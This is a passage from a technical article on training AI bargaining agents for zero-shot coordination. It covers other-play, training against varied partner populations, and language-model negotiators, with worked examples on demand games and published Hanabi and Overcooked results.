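An agent can refuse greedy demands only if it already has a fair split to compare them with, and letting agents commit to a plan leaves 7–3 as stable as 5–5. Other-play is a training method that also picks the split. It comes from research on zero-shot coordination, in which separately trained agents must cooperate the first time they meet.

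### The lever game

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) introduces the method with a game in which two strangers each choose one of ten levers. If they choose the same lever, they receive its reward, and otherwise they get nothing. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth.

Two agents that train together settle on one of the nine better levers and earn 1 every time. Those nine levers differ only in their arbitrary labels, so a different pair will probably settle on a different one. When agents from different pairs meet, they match about one time in nine and earn 0.11 on average. Two strangers who both chose the tenth lever would earn 0.9, but agents never learn that choice through self-play because it earns less with a familiar partner.

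Separately trained bargainers can fail to coordinate in the same way. But unlike players in the lever game, who don't care which of the nine levers they both choose, bargainers have strong preferences about which split they reach.

### The objective and the random relabeling

Self-play looks for the pair of policies, π1 and π2, with the highest expected reward J(π1, π2). Other-play maximizes a different quantity:

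E[J(π1, φ(π2))], averaged over every symmetry φ of the game.

A symmetry φ is a one-to-one renaming of the game's states, actions and observations that leaves its rules unchanged, so the renamed moves lead to the renamed outcomes and observations, with the same rewards. φ(π2) is the partner's policy π2 under the new names.

In the lever game, every reshuffling of the nine levers that pay 1 is a symmetry. No symmetry moves the tenth lever, because it pays 0.9 and swapping it with another would change the rewards. If the policy is "pull lever 3," the relabeled partner is equally likely to pull any of the nine, so the policy scores 0.11. Pulling the tenth lever scores 0.9, so other-play chooses it.

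In training, the agent still plays with a copy of itself. At the start of each episode, the program draws a random symmetry for each copy separately, and each copy sees and acts on the game through its own relabeling for the whole episode. The learning update stays the same, so a developer can add other-play to most self-play algorithms, but has to supply the list of symmetries.

Hu and colleagues argue that other-play is an equilibrium among training methods. If one developer uses it, the other can't do better by choosing a different method, and no other equilibrium of this kind gives a higher reward. Their proof assumes that the objective has a single best policy, but later work showed that this isn't always true.

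### Hanabi scores, and the methods that overtook them

Hu and colleagues tested other-play on Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25, in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other a limited number of hints. Renaming the five colors leaves the game unchanged, which gives 120 symmetries. For each method, they trained 12 agents, one for each combination of four network designs and three random seeds, and paired them all with one another.

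| Training method | Self-play score | Cross-play score |
|---|---|---|
| Base learner | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Base learner with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Base learner with a card-prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Base learner with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The card-prediction task trained the agents to predict whether each card was playable. It raised the cross-play score more than other-play did, so the final score of 22.07 isn't all due to relabeling. Some private conventions also survived. One agent used a hint of any color to tell its partner to play the fifth card, which works no matter how the colors are relabeled.

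The best other-play agent also did better with people than a self-play agent did. Twenty non-expert members of a board game club each played one game with each agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent.

These scores are now mainly of historical interest. *Expected Return Symmetries* (Muglich, Forkel et al., 2025) removed the need to list the symmetries in advance. Its method trains several self-play agents, searches for relabelings that keep the agents' scores high, whether or not they preserve the game's rules, and then uses those relabelings for other-play. With a standard learner, the cross-play score in Hanabi was 4.02 without other-play, 8.61 with all 120 color symmetries, and 21.64 with 11 learned relabelings. Each simulated developer found its own relabelings, so in this game developers didn't need identical lists.

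*High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) uses no relabelings. Many learners receive a small bonus for acting randomly, called an entropy bonus, which keeps them exploring. The agents in this paper get a much larger bonus than usual and, once trained, always take their most likely action. In two-player Hanabi, raising the bonus weight from 0.01 to 0.05 increased the cross-play score from 15.45 to 24.45, above the previous best of 24.30, while the self-play score barely changed, from 24.51 to 24.48. In a newer coordination game called Yokai, however, the gap between self-play and cross-play closed only when the bonus was so large that the agents could no longer learn to play well.

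Most cross-play tests vary only the random seed, but companies that train their own bargainers will also write their own code. To test the effect of such differences, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, built 22 versions of other-play for Yokai that varied in details such as network type and learning-rate schedule. They discarded 11 that played badly even in self-play. Agents from the other 11 averaged 4.89 with partners from the same version and 4.85 with partners from different versions. This is encouraging for separate developers, although one team wrote all the versions and didn't vary the list of symmetries.

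### From levers to demands

In all of these experiments, both players receive the same reward. The nearest precedent for players with separate payoffs is *Modelling Opinion Dynamics at Scale with Deep MARL* (Seier, Kaplowitz and colleagues, 2026), which models how opinions spread. Up to 1,000 agents on a social network guess whether a hidden value is 0 or 1, and each agent's reward depends on being right and on agreeing with its neighbors. Each agent maximizes its own reward, but 0 and 1 are randomly swapped in its view of the game, which prevents agents from agreeing on a first guess before they have any information. None of these studies trained a bargainer. The bargaining results below are derived from the published definitions, and no experiment has confirmed them.

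Renaming the demands isn't a symmetry of the demand game, because a player who demands 7 gets 7 and a player who demands 3 gets 3. The only symmetry is exchanging the two players. Hu and colleagues' definition doesn't include such exchanges, so under it the demand game has no symmetries and other-play is the same as self-play. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) widened the definition to include player exchanges in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*.

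Suppose the learner has separate policies for seat 1 and seat 2, and its reward is the average of the two payoffs. Before each game, the program independently gives each copy of the learner a random seat label, so both copies get the same label half the time.

A pair of policies that demands 7 in seat 1 and 3 in seat 2 earns an average of 5 per player in self-play. Under other-play, both copies demand 3 in a quarter of the games and get 3 each. Both demand 7 in another quarter and get nothing. In the remaining half they split the pie 7–3, so the average is 3.25. A 9–1 pair averages 2.75, and a 5–5 pair still averages 5. Training on the sum of payoffs alone does not favor 5–5 over 9–1, but adding a random exchange of seats does.

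### Why the equal split is the only optimum

Because each copy gets its seat independently, the two demands are independent draws from one policy, a half-and-half mixture of the two seat policies. Call these demands D and D′. Each copy's expected payoff on a pie of 10 is

E[D, if D + D′ ≤ 10, and 0 otherwise].

The two draws come from the same policy, so the other copy's expected payoff is the same. Each is therefore half of the expected total:

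½ × E[D + D′, if D + D′ ≤ 10, and 0 otherwise].

The quantity inside the brackets is never more than 10, so the average payoff is never more than 5. It reaches 5 only if the demands add up to exactly 10 every time. If the policy sometimes demanded x and sometimes a different amount y, the possible totals would include 2x, x + y and 2y, which can't all be 10. The policy must therefore always demand 5.

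The same argument applies to repeated play. After a 5–5 round, both players have seen the same thing, so their next demands are again independent draws from one policy, and the best policy demands 5 again. The players can't take turns getting 7 in a 7–3 split because they have no way to decide who gets it first.

The proof doesn't guarantee that training finds the optimum. On the 3/5/7 pie, a policy that demands 3 with probability 5/7 and 7 with probability 2/7 earns about 3.57 on average when paired with a copy of itself. If it starts demanding 5 occasionally, the pair's average payoff falls, so a learner that improves its policy in small steps can get stuck there. If each agent maximizes its own payoff, as in Seier and colleagues' version, there are also mixed equilibria in which each agent earns only 3 on average. For example, both agents can demand 3 with probability 3/7 and 7 with probability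 4/7.

The best policy is sometimes random even without such traps. If the pie is 9 and demands must be whole units, nobody can demand exactly half. The best other-play policy demands 4 nine times in ten and 5 otherwise, which earns 4.05 on average, compared with 4 for always demanding 4. Treutlein and colleagues point out that because the best policy can be random, learners built to find a single best action can't optimize their version of the objective. They used a learner that adjusts probabilities directly.

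The newer Hanabi methods don't obviously carry over to bargaining. Learned relabelings preserve the score of good joint policies, and 7–3, 5–5 and 3–7 all have the same total. A search that compared only totals could treat the three splits as interchangeable, like the nine levers, and then it would have no reason to choose 5–5. (The formal definition also takes account of exploratory actions, so it might exclude some of these relabelings.)

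A large entropy bonus keeps the training partner nearly random, and a demand of 3 gives the highest average total against a random partner. When the reward is the sum of payoffs, the most likely demand on the 3/5/7 pie drops from 5 to 3 once the weight on the bonus exceeds about 3.6. Two agents that both demand 3 would leave 4 units unclaimed. Forkel and colleagues found a similar failure in a toy communication game, where enough randomness in training to remove arbitrary conventions also made the best available policy look too risky.

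### The 3/5/7 example

An agent successfully trained with other-play always demands 5, whatever share q of its eventual partners is greedy, because those partners play no part in its training. It behaves like the first section's fixed agent, which always demands half. No partner can exploit it, but it gets nothing from partners that demand 7, so it earns less than a selfish agent once q passes 40 percent. When 90 percent of partners are greedy, it earns 0.5 per game and a selfish agent earns 3.

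A developer who learns that an opponent uses other-play should train its agent to demand 5, but an agent that another company has already frozen at a demand of 7 can't adjust.

A company that uses other-play therefore has good reason to expect compatible demands if the other company uses it too. Other-play doesn't teach an agent to deal with partners trained in other ways, a skill that training against varied partners is meant to teach.

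### When the players want different things

The demand game is a favorable case because both players can reach a split by making the same demand. The symmetric game from Stastny and colleagues, often called Bach or Stravinsky after its two activities, has no such option. The players earn (3, 2) or (2, 3) if they choose the same activity and nothing otherwise. Swapping both the players' roles and the activities' names leaves the game unchanged, so the players' favorite activities are equivalent.

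Other-play must therefore give both players the same probability p of choosing their favorite. They match when one chooses its favorite and the other doesn't, which happens with probability 2p(1 − p). The two payoffs in a match sum to 5, so the average payoff per player is 5p(1 − p). This is highest when p is one half, where each player averages 1.25, while a shared coin would give each an average of 2.5.

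The 1.25 outcome isn't an equilibrium either. If the partner always chooses its favorite, the two agents' choices match half the time, so the partner earns 1.5 and the other-play agent earns 1.0. Measured against a share of 1.25, the other-play agent's exploitability is 0.25. If both developers notice this and make their agents always choose their own favorites, the agents never match and both get nothing. Agents that each maximize their own payoff under the same relabeling would settle at an equilibrium, choosing their favorite 60 percent of the time and earning 1.2 each.

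Adding a shared coin isn't enough to reach 2.5. The two sides of a fair coin are interchangeable, so "Bach on heads" and "Bach on tails" are equally good conventions. Other-play randomizes between them, so the agents again choose different activities half the time. They need a signal with a fixed meaning, such as a screen that displays the name of one activity. The rule "do what the screen shows" stays the same when the activities exchange names.

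Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026) tested a signal of this kind in *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*. Two agents had to pick the same card out of five and could point at cards for seven steps before choosing. Agents trained with other-play alone still did no better than chance, because other-play had removed every reason to prefer one card. The researchers then let each agent see which part of the scene its partner's network was attending to, and trained both to focus on the cards and follow each other's focus. These agents picked the same card 87 percent of the time with their training partners and 82 percent with partners from other runs.

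Those agents did equally well whichever card they matched on. In Bach or Stravinsky, each player does better if the pair settles on its favorite activity, so each has a reason to keep its attention there until the other gives in. Two companies would also have to let each other's agents read part of their networks' internal state. A public randomizer that names an outcome would be simpler, but both companies would have to agree to obey it.

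### Several best policies that don't fit together

Treutlein and colleagues showed that other-play can have more than one best policy, and that agents trained on different ones may fail to coordinate. Their example has two levers and two rounds. In each round, the players earn 1 if they pull the same lever and lose 1 if they don't. Each player sees the other's first pull before the second round.

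In the first round, the players can only choose at random. If they happen to match, they can coordinate in the second round by both repeating their choice or both switching to the other lever. Either plan earns 0.5 on average over the two rounds. If one player plans to repeat and the other plans to switch, they always choose different levers after a match, and the average falls to −0.5. In the experiments, some other-play runs learned to repeat and others learned to switch.

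Muglich and colleagues explain that a third lever removes the ambiguity. After a match, repeating is the only obvious plan, since switching would mean choosing between two other levers. After a miss, both players can move to the one lever neither has pulled. The researchers' learned relabelings don't help in the two-lever version, because the plans to repeat and to switch still end up in separate groups.

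The same problem would affect bargainers that play Bach or Stravinsky for two rounds. Once they match in the first round, they can stay with that activity or take turns. Staying gives one player 6 and the other 4, while taking turns gives both 5. Other-play doesn't favor either plan, because the total is 10 either way and each player is equally likely to be the one who gets 6. If both agents follow the same plan, they average 3.125 each over the two rounds, including games where they fail to match in the first round. If one stays and the other switches, they average 1.875. Other-play can therefore produce agents that deadlock because one has learned to take turns and the other hasn't.

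Treutlein and colleagues' remedy is a tie-breaking rule that works in four steps.

1. Each developer trains several other-play policies, up to 32 in the experiments.
2. The developer records games played by each policy and removes the arbitrary labels. The first action in the record becomes 0, the next new one becomes 1, and so on.
3. A neural network with random but fixed weights turns each record into a number, and the developer averages the numbers for each policy.
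4. The developer deploys the policy with the highest average.

If every developer uses the same network, they should all choose the same kind of policy. In two small lever games, policies chosen this way came close to the best possible cross-play score. Treutlein and colleagues prove that other-play with tie-breaking is optimal for the problem of coordinating without shared labels.

They still consider the remedy unsatisfactory, because developers who can agree on an arbitrary network could have agreed on an arbitrary convention, which zero-shot coordination was supposed to avoid. They suggest that natural preferences, such as one for simple policies, might be acceptable tie-breakers. For bargainers, a rule that prefers smaller differences in payoff would select turn-taking, but other-play doesn't supply that rule, and both developers would have to adopt it.

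### Games without a symmetry

Many negotiations have no symmetry for other-play to use. One example is the asymmetric version of Bach or Stravinsky with payoffs of (4, 1) and (2, 2), which is used in experiments in a later section. Its only symmetry leaves everything as it is, so other-play becomes self-play. If the reward is the sum of the payoffs, self-play chooses the first activity, which pays one player four times as much as the other.

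Small differences between the players have the same effect. In Treutlein and colleagues' second example, a lever game, one player has an extra task in the last round. The task has nothing to do with the earlier rounds, but it distinguishes the players, so under the best other-play policies, one designated player switches levers after a miss in the first round and the other stays. Treutlein and colleagues consider the choice of player arbitrary and would prefer a policy in which both choose at random, but that policy has a lower other-play score.

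The demand game is just as sensitive. If one bargainer also had to file a report after the deal, exchanging the players would change the game. The policies could use the report to tell the seats apart, and 7–3 would again earn the same total as 5–5. The order of moves matters too. Suppose a coin decides which player proposes a split, and the other accepts or refuses. Exchanging the players is still a symmetry, but each player averages 5 whether the rule gives the proposer 7 or 5, so other-play gives no reason to choose between the two rules.

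Developers could describe the game differently to restore the symmetry, for example by ignoring the report, but both of them would have to do so. Deciding which features of a game count is a modeling choice that can change the result a lot. In the cooking game OvercookedV2, earlier researchers reported a cross-play score of 47 for other-play, while Benintendi and colleagues got 116.8. They attribute the gain to showing each agent the kitchen from its own position, because agents with the original view also formed conventions around fixed locations, which relabeling the ingredients didn't remove.

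Finding every symmetry of a large game is also computationally hard, so two developers may not find the same ones even if they try. Muglich and colleagues' agents coped with different lists of symmetries in Hanabi, where everyone gains when strategies match. In the demand game, a missing symmetry can be the one that makes the split fair. Suppose Company A counts the exchange of players as a symmetry, so its agent demands 5. Company B uses the original definition, which leaves out that exchange, so its agent goes through ordinary self-play and may learn to demand 7. If it does, the two agents deadlock even though both companies used other-play.

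## Training against many different partners

Other-play gives a bargainer no practice with partners that demand 7. A developer can instead train one agent to do well with every member of a partner population, a set of partners that behave differently. Most research on this method uses games in which both players receive the same reward. In bargaining, the method teaches an agent to close deals with stubborn partners, which gives other developers a reason to build stubborn agents.

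### Average or worst case

The developer first collects partner policies and freezes them. The agent then plays against randomly chosen partners from this collection and updates by ordinary reinforcement learning. If it maximizes its average payoff, it learns a best response to that mix of partners.

A cautious developer could instead maximize the payoff with the worst partner. In the 3/5/7 example, the agent then always demands 3, even if only one partner in a thousand is greedy, and its exploitability is 2.

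The outcome is better if the developer minimizes regret, which is how much less the agent earns with a partner than the best reply to that partner would have earned. Demanding 3 has a regret of 2 with a fair partner, and demanding 5 has a regret of 3 with a greedy one. If the agent demands 3 in 60 percent of games and 5 in the rest, its average regret is 1.2 with either partner, and no other mix has a lower maximum. A partner that demands 7 then earns 4.2 on average, less than the 5 it would get by being fair. The same is true for any greedy demand x, because the agent yields with probability (10 − x)/5 and the partner earns x(10 − x)/5, which is always below 5. The cost is that the agent averages only 3.8 with fair partners. (This is arithmetic on the example, not an experimental result.)

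### Where the partners come from

The cheapest way to build a population is to train several pairs in self-play from different random seeds. Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*, describe several ways to add variety:

- Old checkpoints. The developer saves copies of each agent from the start, middle and end of training, to represent partners with different levels of skill.
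- Shaped rewards. Each partner trains with its own random bonuses, which give it a bias.
- Diversity terms. The training objective rewards the population for covering many different behaviors.

Another family of methods looks for partners that do well in self-play but badly with the existing population. *PopGen* (Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a language model to write many descriptions of how a player might behave and select the best ones. The model turns each description into a short program that plays the game. A second model checks whether the program's play matches its description, and the first model revises the program if it doesn't.

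In a demand game, the method used to generate training partners affects what the agent learns. In Torsell's simulations, 82 percent of selfish pairs settled on the equal split, so a population built from different seeds would consist mostly of fair partners, and the best response to it is to demand half. A method that searches for incompatible partners would add 7–3 and 3–7 pairs. If all three splits were equally common, demanding 5 would still be best for a selfish agent. But if the developer then removed the partners that demand 3, reasoning that no competitor would deploy one, half of the remaining partners would demand 7 and the agent would learn to demand 3.

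How often the agent meets each partner matters as much as which partners are in the population. In Teiletche and colleagues' training, the agent meets partners more often if it does badly with them. On the 3/5/7 pie, an agent that demands 5 does badly only with greedy partners. If 30 percent of partners are greedy and this rule makes each of them twice as likely to come up, the agent meets greedy partners 46 percent of the time. That is above the 40 percent threshold, so the agent concedes, which it wouldn't do with equal sampling.

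*ConventionPlay* (Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin, 2026) corrects for uneven populations in another way. It groups partners into conventions (sets of strategies that work well together) and samples every convention equally often. In one game with a lopsided population, this raised the agent's reward by up to 40 percent when its test partners were spread evenly across conventions. Equal sampling assumes that a new partner is equally likely to follow any convention, and a company has little evidence for or against that assumption before its bargainer has met any partners.

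### An agent that can't tell partners apart

Suppose each agent makes a single demand and knows nothing about its partner. Company A trains its agent on a population with 30 percent greedy partners, and the agent demands 5. Company B uses the same code on a population with 60 percent greedy partners, and its agent demands 3. When the two agents meet, they reach a deal but leave 2 of the 10 units unclaimed.

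Deadlocks can occur if a training population contains partners that are too soft. If more than 71 percent of Company C's training partners demand 3 and the rest demand 5, C's agent learns to demand 7 and gets nothing when it meets A's. Each company's agent is a best response to its own population, and no company can see which populations the others used.

### An agent that remembers

An agent that bargains repeatedly with the same partner can learn who it is facing. Sriraman and colleagues use a network with memory that carries information from one round to the next. The network learns to identify its partner without being programmed to, because doing so earns more across a varied population of partners.

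Suppose 30 percent of partners are greedy. Greedy partners demand 7 in 90 percent of rounds and fair ones do so in 10 percent, perhaps by mistake. After a single demand of 7, the probability that the partner is greedy is 0.27/(0.27 + 0.07), or 79 percent. The probability that the partner will demand 7 again in the next round is then about 74 percent, so the agent should concede.

If partners never make mistakes and the agent can see their demands, it can identify each partner after one round. The agent then demands 5 from fair partners and 3 from greedy ones for the rest of the match. The table shows total payoffs over ten rounds.

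| Agent | Agent's total with a fair partner | Fair partner's total | Agent's total with a stubborn partner | Stubborn partner's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always demands 5 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Always demands 3 | 30 | 50 | 30 | 70 |
| Remembers, opens with 5 | 50 | 50 | 27 | 63 |
| Remembers, opens with 3 | 48 | 50 | 30 | 70 |

An agent that opens with 5 loses 3 units against a stubborn, greedy partner, and one that opens with 3 loses 2 against a fair partner. Opening with 5 is therefore better as long as fewer than 40 percent of partners are greedy, the same threshold as before. With memory, however, the threshold affects only the first round. Company A's and Company B's agents would now make different first demands but treat known partners alike.

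An agent that sees only its own payoff learns less about its partner, because a demand of 3 succeeds with everyone. It has to demand 5 to learn anything. Over ten rounds, this test is worthwhile unless more than 87 percent of partners are greedy.

### What adaptive agents pay for stubbornness

Over ten rounds with an agent that remembers and opens with 5, a fair partner gets 50 units and a stubborn one gets 63. A developer who knows this has reason to make its own agent stubborn if matches last at least four rounds, because 7 units in each of three rounds is more than 5 in each of four. The stubborn agent needs no skill, since it only demands 7 every time. In Cao and colleagues' mixed community, selfish agents similarly took more when they could recognize which partners would give way.

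The gain from stubbornness shrinks as more developers choose it, because stubborn agents get nothing from one another. Suppose every developer deploys either a stubborn agent or an adaptive one that remembers earlier rounds and opens with 5, and agents meet at random for ten rounds. The two types earn the same when 32.5 percent of agents are stubborn. Both average about 4.25 units per round, compared with 5 if every agent were adaptive or always demanded 5. A developer that retrained on this mix would still open with 5, since fewer than 40 percent of partners are stubborn, and would still concede to the stubborn ones afterward.

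Each adaptive agent does well for its own company, and when its partner is frozen, it does much better than an agent that never yields. But agents that always demand 5 protect everyone else, because a stubborn agent earns nothing from them. Flexibility also makes agents exploitable well beyond this example, as a later section explains.

### Experiments with a shared reward

Most of these experiments use common-payoff games, in which all players receive the same reward, so an agent that follows its partner's convention earns as much as the partner does. A stubborn partner may hold the pair to a worse convention, but it loses as much as the agent, so its developer gains nothing from the stubbornness. These experiments are therefore good evidence about whether agents can recognize and adapt to unfamiliar partners, but not about how much such a partner could gain at their expense.

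Teiletche and colleagues tested their agents in four games with scripted partners that weren't in any training population. They compared each agent's average score and its worst-case score, which is its score with the partner it did worst with. In Overcooked, where two cooks make and serve soup, their method's worst-case score averaged 31.2, compared with 11.2 for the best earlier method and zero for training on self-play partners. That score varied widely, with a standard deviation of 44.6 across five runs. In a game about meeting at a landmark, the worst-case scores of their method and the best earlier one were nearly equal, at 1.41 and 1.40.

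Population size also mattered in Overcooked. Agents trained with one or two distinct partner behaviors always failed completely with at least one test partner, while the worst-case score rose sharply with three or more. Adding a fourth behavior increased the average score by 34 percent, and adding more than four helped little. The self-play populations contained mostly partners that fetched onions, so agents trained on them almost never learned to fetch onions themselves. Similarly, a bargainer trained only with partners who demand 5 has no incentive to learn how to respond to a demand for 7.

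A bigger population doesn't always help, though. Ni and colleagues built a game in which one player sends a signal for a number between 1 and 4 and the other guesses it. Each pair of agents had its own code, so the guesser had to work out a new partner's code over 16 rounds. As the population grew, a single agent trained on all the partners stopped adapting to each one and used one policy that did acceptably with everyone.

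Their alternative is to group similar partners, train a specialist for each group, and choose a specialist during play based on what the partner seems to intend. They measure similarity by cross-play, in which two pairs swap partners and their total score after the swap is divided by their total score before it. In the demand game, if the score is the sum of payoffs, a 5–5 pair and a 7–3 pair have a similarity of 0.4. They earn 20 in total before the swap but only 8 after it, because one of the new pairs deadlocks. The method could therefore separate the equilibria without anyone labeling them, but the specialist for partners that demand 7 would still demand 3.

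### Varying the game instead of the partner

In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (Jha, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025), agents train in self-play but on a huge number of tasks. The first test was a grid where two players had to step onto different green squares. Pairs that train on a single layout learn arbitrary rules, such as "red goes up and blue goes down," which fail with partners from other pairs. Training against a population teaches an agent to take whichever square its partner doesn't, but only on the layout it has seen.

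Jha and colleagues trained one policy on layouts with randomly placed players and squares, excluding the test layout. Paired with partners from other training runs, it earned a normalized score of 0.931 on the test layout, close to the 0.955 of an agent that always replied perfectly. They then built a generator that can produce about 10^17 Overcooked kitchens. In a study with people, agents trained on these kitchens outscored agents trained with populations, and participants rated them above those from all other methods.

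Varying the game might help bargainers less. If the size of the pie changes from game to game, a pair has to learn a proportion instead of memorizing demands of 7 and 3. But "the player in seat 1 takes 70 percent" uses the whole pie every time, just as an equal split does, so changing the pie gives the pair no reason to prefer an equal split. Hiding the seat labels, as in other-play, would give it one. Changing the players' costs and alternatives would force the pair to learn a rule for unequal positions, but a pair trained by another company could learn a different rule.

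### Testing whether a partner can adapt

Agents trained against frozen partners learn to follow, and two followers can have trouble coordinating. In one of Sriraman and colleagues' games, two agents build an object together and each must commit to a plan. Agents trained with earlier methods often repeated harmless actions while each waited for the other to choose. ConventionPlay avoids this by training in three steps.

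1. Self-play from different seeds produces agents that each follow one fixed convention.
2. Each of a second group of agents trains only against partners from a limited subset of the conventions, so it can adapt to some conventions but not all.
3. The final agent trains against both groups.

The final agent doesn't know whether a new partner can change conventions, and some conventions score higher than others. It learns to try a better one before settling. The table compares the agent's scores with those of agents trained against self-play partners and their old checkpoints, using the versions of the games in which every convention had a different value.

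| Game | ConventionPlay, fixed partners | Checkpoint training, fixed partners | ConventionPlay, adaptive partners | Checkpoint training, adaptive partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the same action | 36.6 | 37.4 | 52.6 | 24.0 |
| Meeting at a landmark | 60.6 | 56.5 | 66.1 | 53.7 |
| Building an object | 44.7 | 38.9 | 53.7 | 14.5 |

Overall, Sriraman and colleagues report gains of 10 to 50 percent with adaptive partners and losses of at most 5 percent with fixed ones, but some losses were larger. In a version of the building game where only some conventions were better than others, ConventionPlay scored 74.3 with fixed partners, compared with 81.3 for the best earlier method. Its agent also takes longer to settle. When a partner stuck to the worst convention in the 20-round matching game, ConventionPlay's agent took 3 to 6 rounds to give in, while most others took 1 to 3.

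In a shared-reward game, both players benefit from the better convention. In a bargain, an agent trained on its own payoff would try to move its partner to the split that gives the agent the most. Suppose the agent demands 7 for the first two rounds of a ten-round match, then switches to 5 if its partner has not yielded. An adaptive partner, which remembers earlier rounds, opens with 5, deadlocks once, then treats the agent as stubborn and yields. The agent earns 63, compared with the 50 it would earn by demanding 5 throughout. A partner that always demands 5 never yields, so the agent earns 40. Trying for 7 therefore earns more on average when more than 43 percent of the partners that open with 5 are adaptive. If two agents that learned this plan meet, they deadlock in the first round, each treats the other as stubborn, and both may drop to 3.

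Conceding slowly could also be useful. If an agent demands 5 for the first 6 of 20 rounds before conceding, a partner that always demands 7 earns 98 units, slightly less than the 100 it would get from 20 equal splits. Six rounds is at the top of the range for how long ConventionPlay's agent held out. But with a frozen stubborn partner, the agent loses 3 units for every round it waits. Training will shorten the wait to whatever the agent needs to identify its partner, unless some greedy partners in the population eventually lower their demands.

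A developer can teach an agent to resist greed by including training partners that respond to resistance. Suppose some greedy partners in the population switch to demanding 5 after six deadlocks, and the others never switch. Over 20 rounds, holding out through those deadlocks earns the agent 70 units if the partner switches and 42 if it doesn't, while conceding after the first deadlock earns 57. The agent therefore learns to hold out if more than 54 percent of the greedy partners switch, and real partners then stop benefiting from stubbornness. Sriraman and colleagues' partners adapt to the agent's behavior, but nobody has reported training a bargainer against a mixed population like this one.

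### Opponents chosen with a bargaining rule

The 113-agent tournament from the first section came from *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search with Generative Models* (Li, Lanctot and colleagues, 2023), which trained bargainers against a population that grew during training. They played Deal or No Deal, a game in which two players with private values divide books, hats and basketballs.

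1. Each player's set starts with a single policy, such as one that acts at random.
2. The program simulates every pairing of the policies and records the payoffs in a table.
3. A rule applied to the table decides how often to use each policy.
4. Each player trains a best response to the other side's mix, adds it to its set, and the process repeats from step 2.

The study's main contribution was a new way to train the best responses in step 4. The agent searches ahead before each move, and a neural network estimates what the agent can't see, such as the partner's private values. In step 3, the study tried mixing opponents to maximize the Nash product, in addition to using the usual equilibrium rules. This tended to find outcomes that left little value unclaimed.

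On the 3/5/7 pie, this rule doesn't determine a unique opponent. Always playing 5–5 gives a Nash product of 25, and so does playing 7–3 half the time and 3–7 the other half, because each player averages 5. If the rule selects the mix, an agent training alone against the other side faces partners that demand 3 and 7 equally often. Demanding 7 then earns the agent 3.5 on average, compared with 3 for demanding 3 and 2.5 for demanding 5, so a fair mix of opponents can train a greedy agent.

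During play, the agent also estimated which policy in the population its partner was using. After every move it updated this estimate by Bayes' rule, as in the example above, and searched ahead for the best reply. When the best agents negotiated with people, the total value and the Nash product were about as high as when people negotiated with each other. The players bargained for separate payoffs, so this is better evidence for bargainers than the shared-reward results. But both measures combine the two players' payoffs, so they don't show how much a stubborn person could have taken from the agent.

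### Language models with one or two training opponents

Recent studies of language-model negotiators use far smaller populations than the cooperative experiments. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* trained two sizes of Qwen3, an open model, against a single frozen opponent, GPT-4.1. The study used a fixed opponent to keep the learning problem stable and to avoid two learners drifting together into strange behavior, and it chose GPT-4.1 because that model bargains well enough to be worth learning from.

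But GPT-4.1 also has weaknesses. A separate tournament of five models in the study included scenarios where no price could benefit both sides. GPT-4.1, selling to OpenAI's reasoning model o3, accepted a losing deal in 11.5 percent of these scenarios, whereas o3 never did against a copy of itself. A model trained against one opponent could learn to rely on such mistakes. The trained Qwen models didn't do so here, because their opponents made almost no losing deals.

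The models first imitated recorded negotiations between two copies of DeepSeek-R1, then trained with reinforcement learning against GPT-4.1. The researchers tested them against GPT-4.1 and against o3-mini, which was not part of either training stage. In the table, the surplus is the gap between the most the buyer would pay and the least the seller would accept, and the shares cover only closed deals.

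| Measure | Opponent | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model's share of the surplus as buyer | GPT-4.1 | 22.4% | 40.8% | 20.4% |
| Smaller model's share of the surplus as buyer | o3-mini (unseen) | 11.2% | 36.1% | 11.6% |
| Larger model's deal rate as seller | GPT-4.1 | 97.3% | 49.3% | 99.0% |
| Larger model's deal rate as seller | o3-mini (unseen) | 94.5% | 41.0% | 95.5% |

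The effects of training, including the unwanted ones, carried over to the unseen opponent. Imitation taught the models to hold out for better terms, which led the larger model to miss deals with both opponents. Reinforcement learning restored the deals but lost the better terms. The worst sign of poor transfer was that, when no good deal existed, the smaller model sold at a loss in 6.5 percent of cases with o3-mini after reinforcement learning, compared with 4 percent with GPT-4.1. The untrained model did so in 4 percent of cases with either opponent. The study recommends training against a variety of opponents but didn't test this.

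*Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* trained four sizes of Gemma 4, Google's open model, as sellers. They faced GPT-5.4-mini as the buyer in 80 percent of training negotiations and GPT-5.5 in the rest. The study then tested each seller in 1,152 negotiations with two buyers it had not trained against, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra. A seller scored between 0 and 1 for a deal and −0.3 for no deal. With the same learning rate for every size, training raised the score by 0.001 for the smallest model and 0.078 for the largest. Tripling the rate improved scores at early checkpoints for every size, and the second-smallest model gained 0.089 at the higher rate.

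At the lower learning rate, most of the larger models' gain came out of the buyer's share. For the largest seller, the buyer's loss equaled 93 percent of the seller's gain, and the two sides' combined value didn't measurably change. At the higher rate, the buyer's loss equaled 48 percent of the seller's gain, and the combined value rose. The smallest model got more from each deal at the lower rate but closed fewer deals, so its score hardly changed. The larger sellers also learned to open with terms that favored them. At the higher rate, the largest model did so in 99.7 percent of negotiations, up from 26 percent before training.

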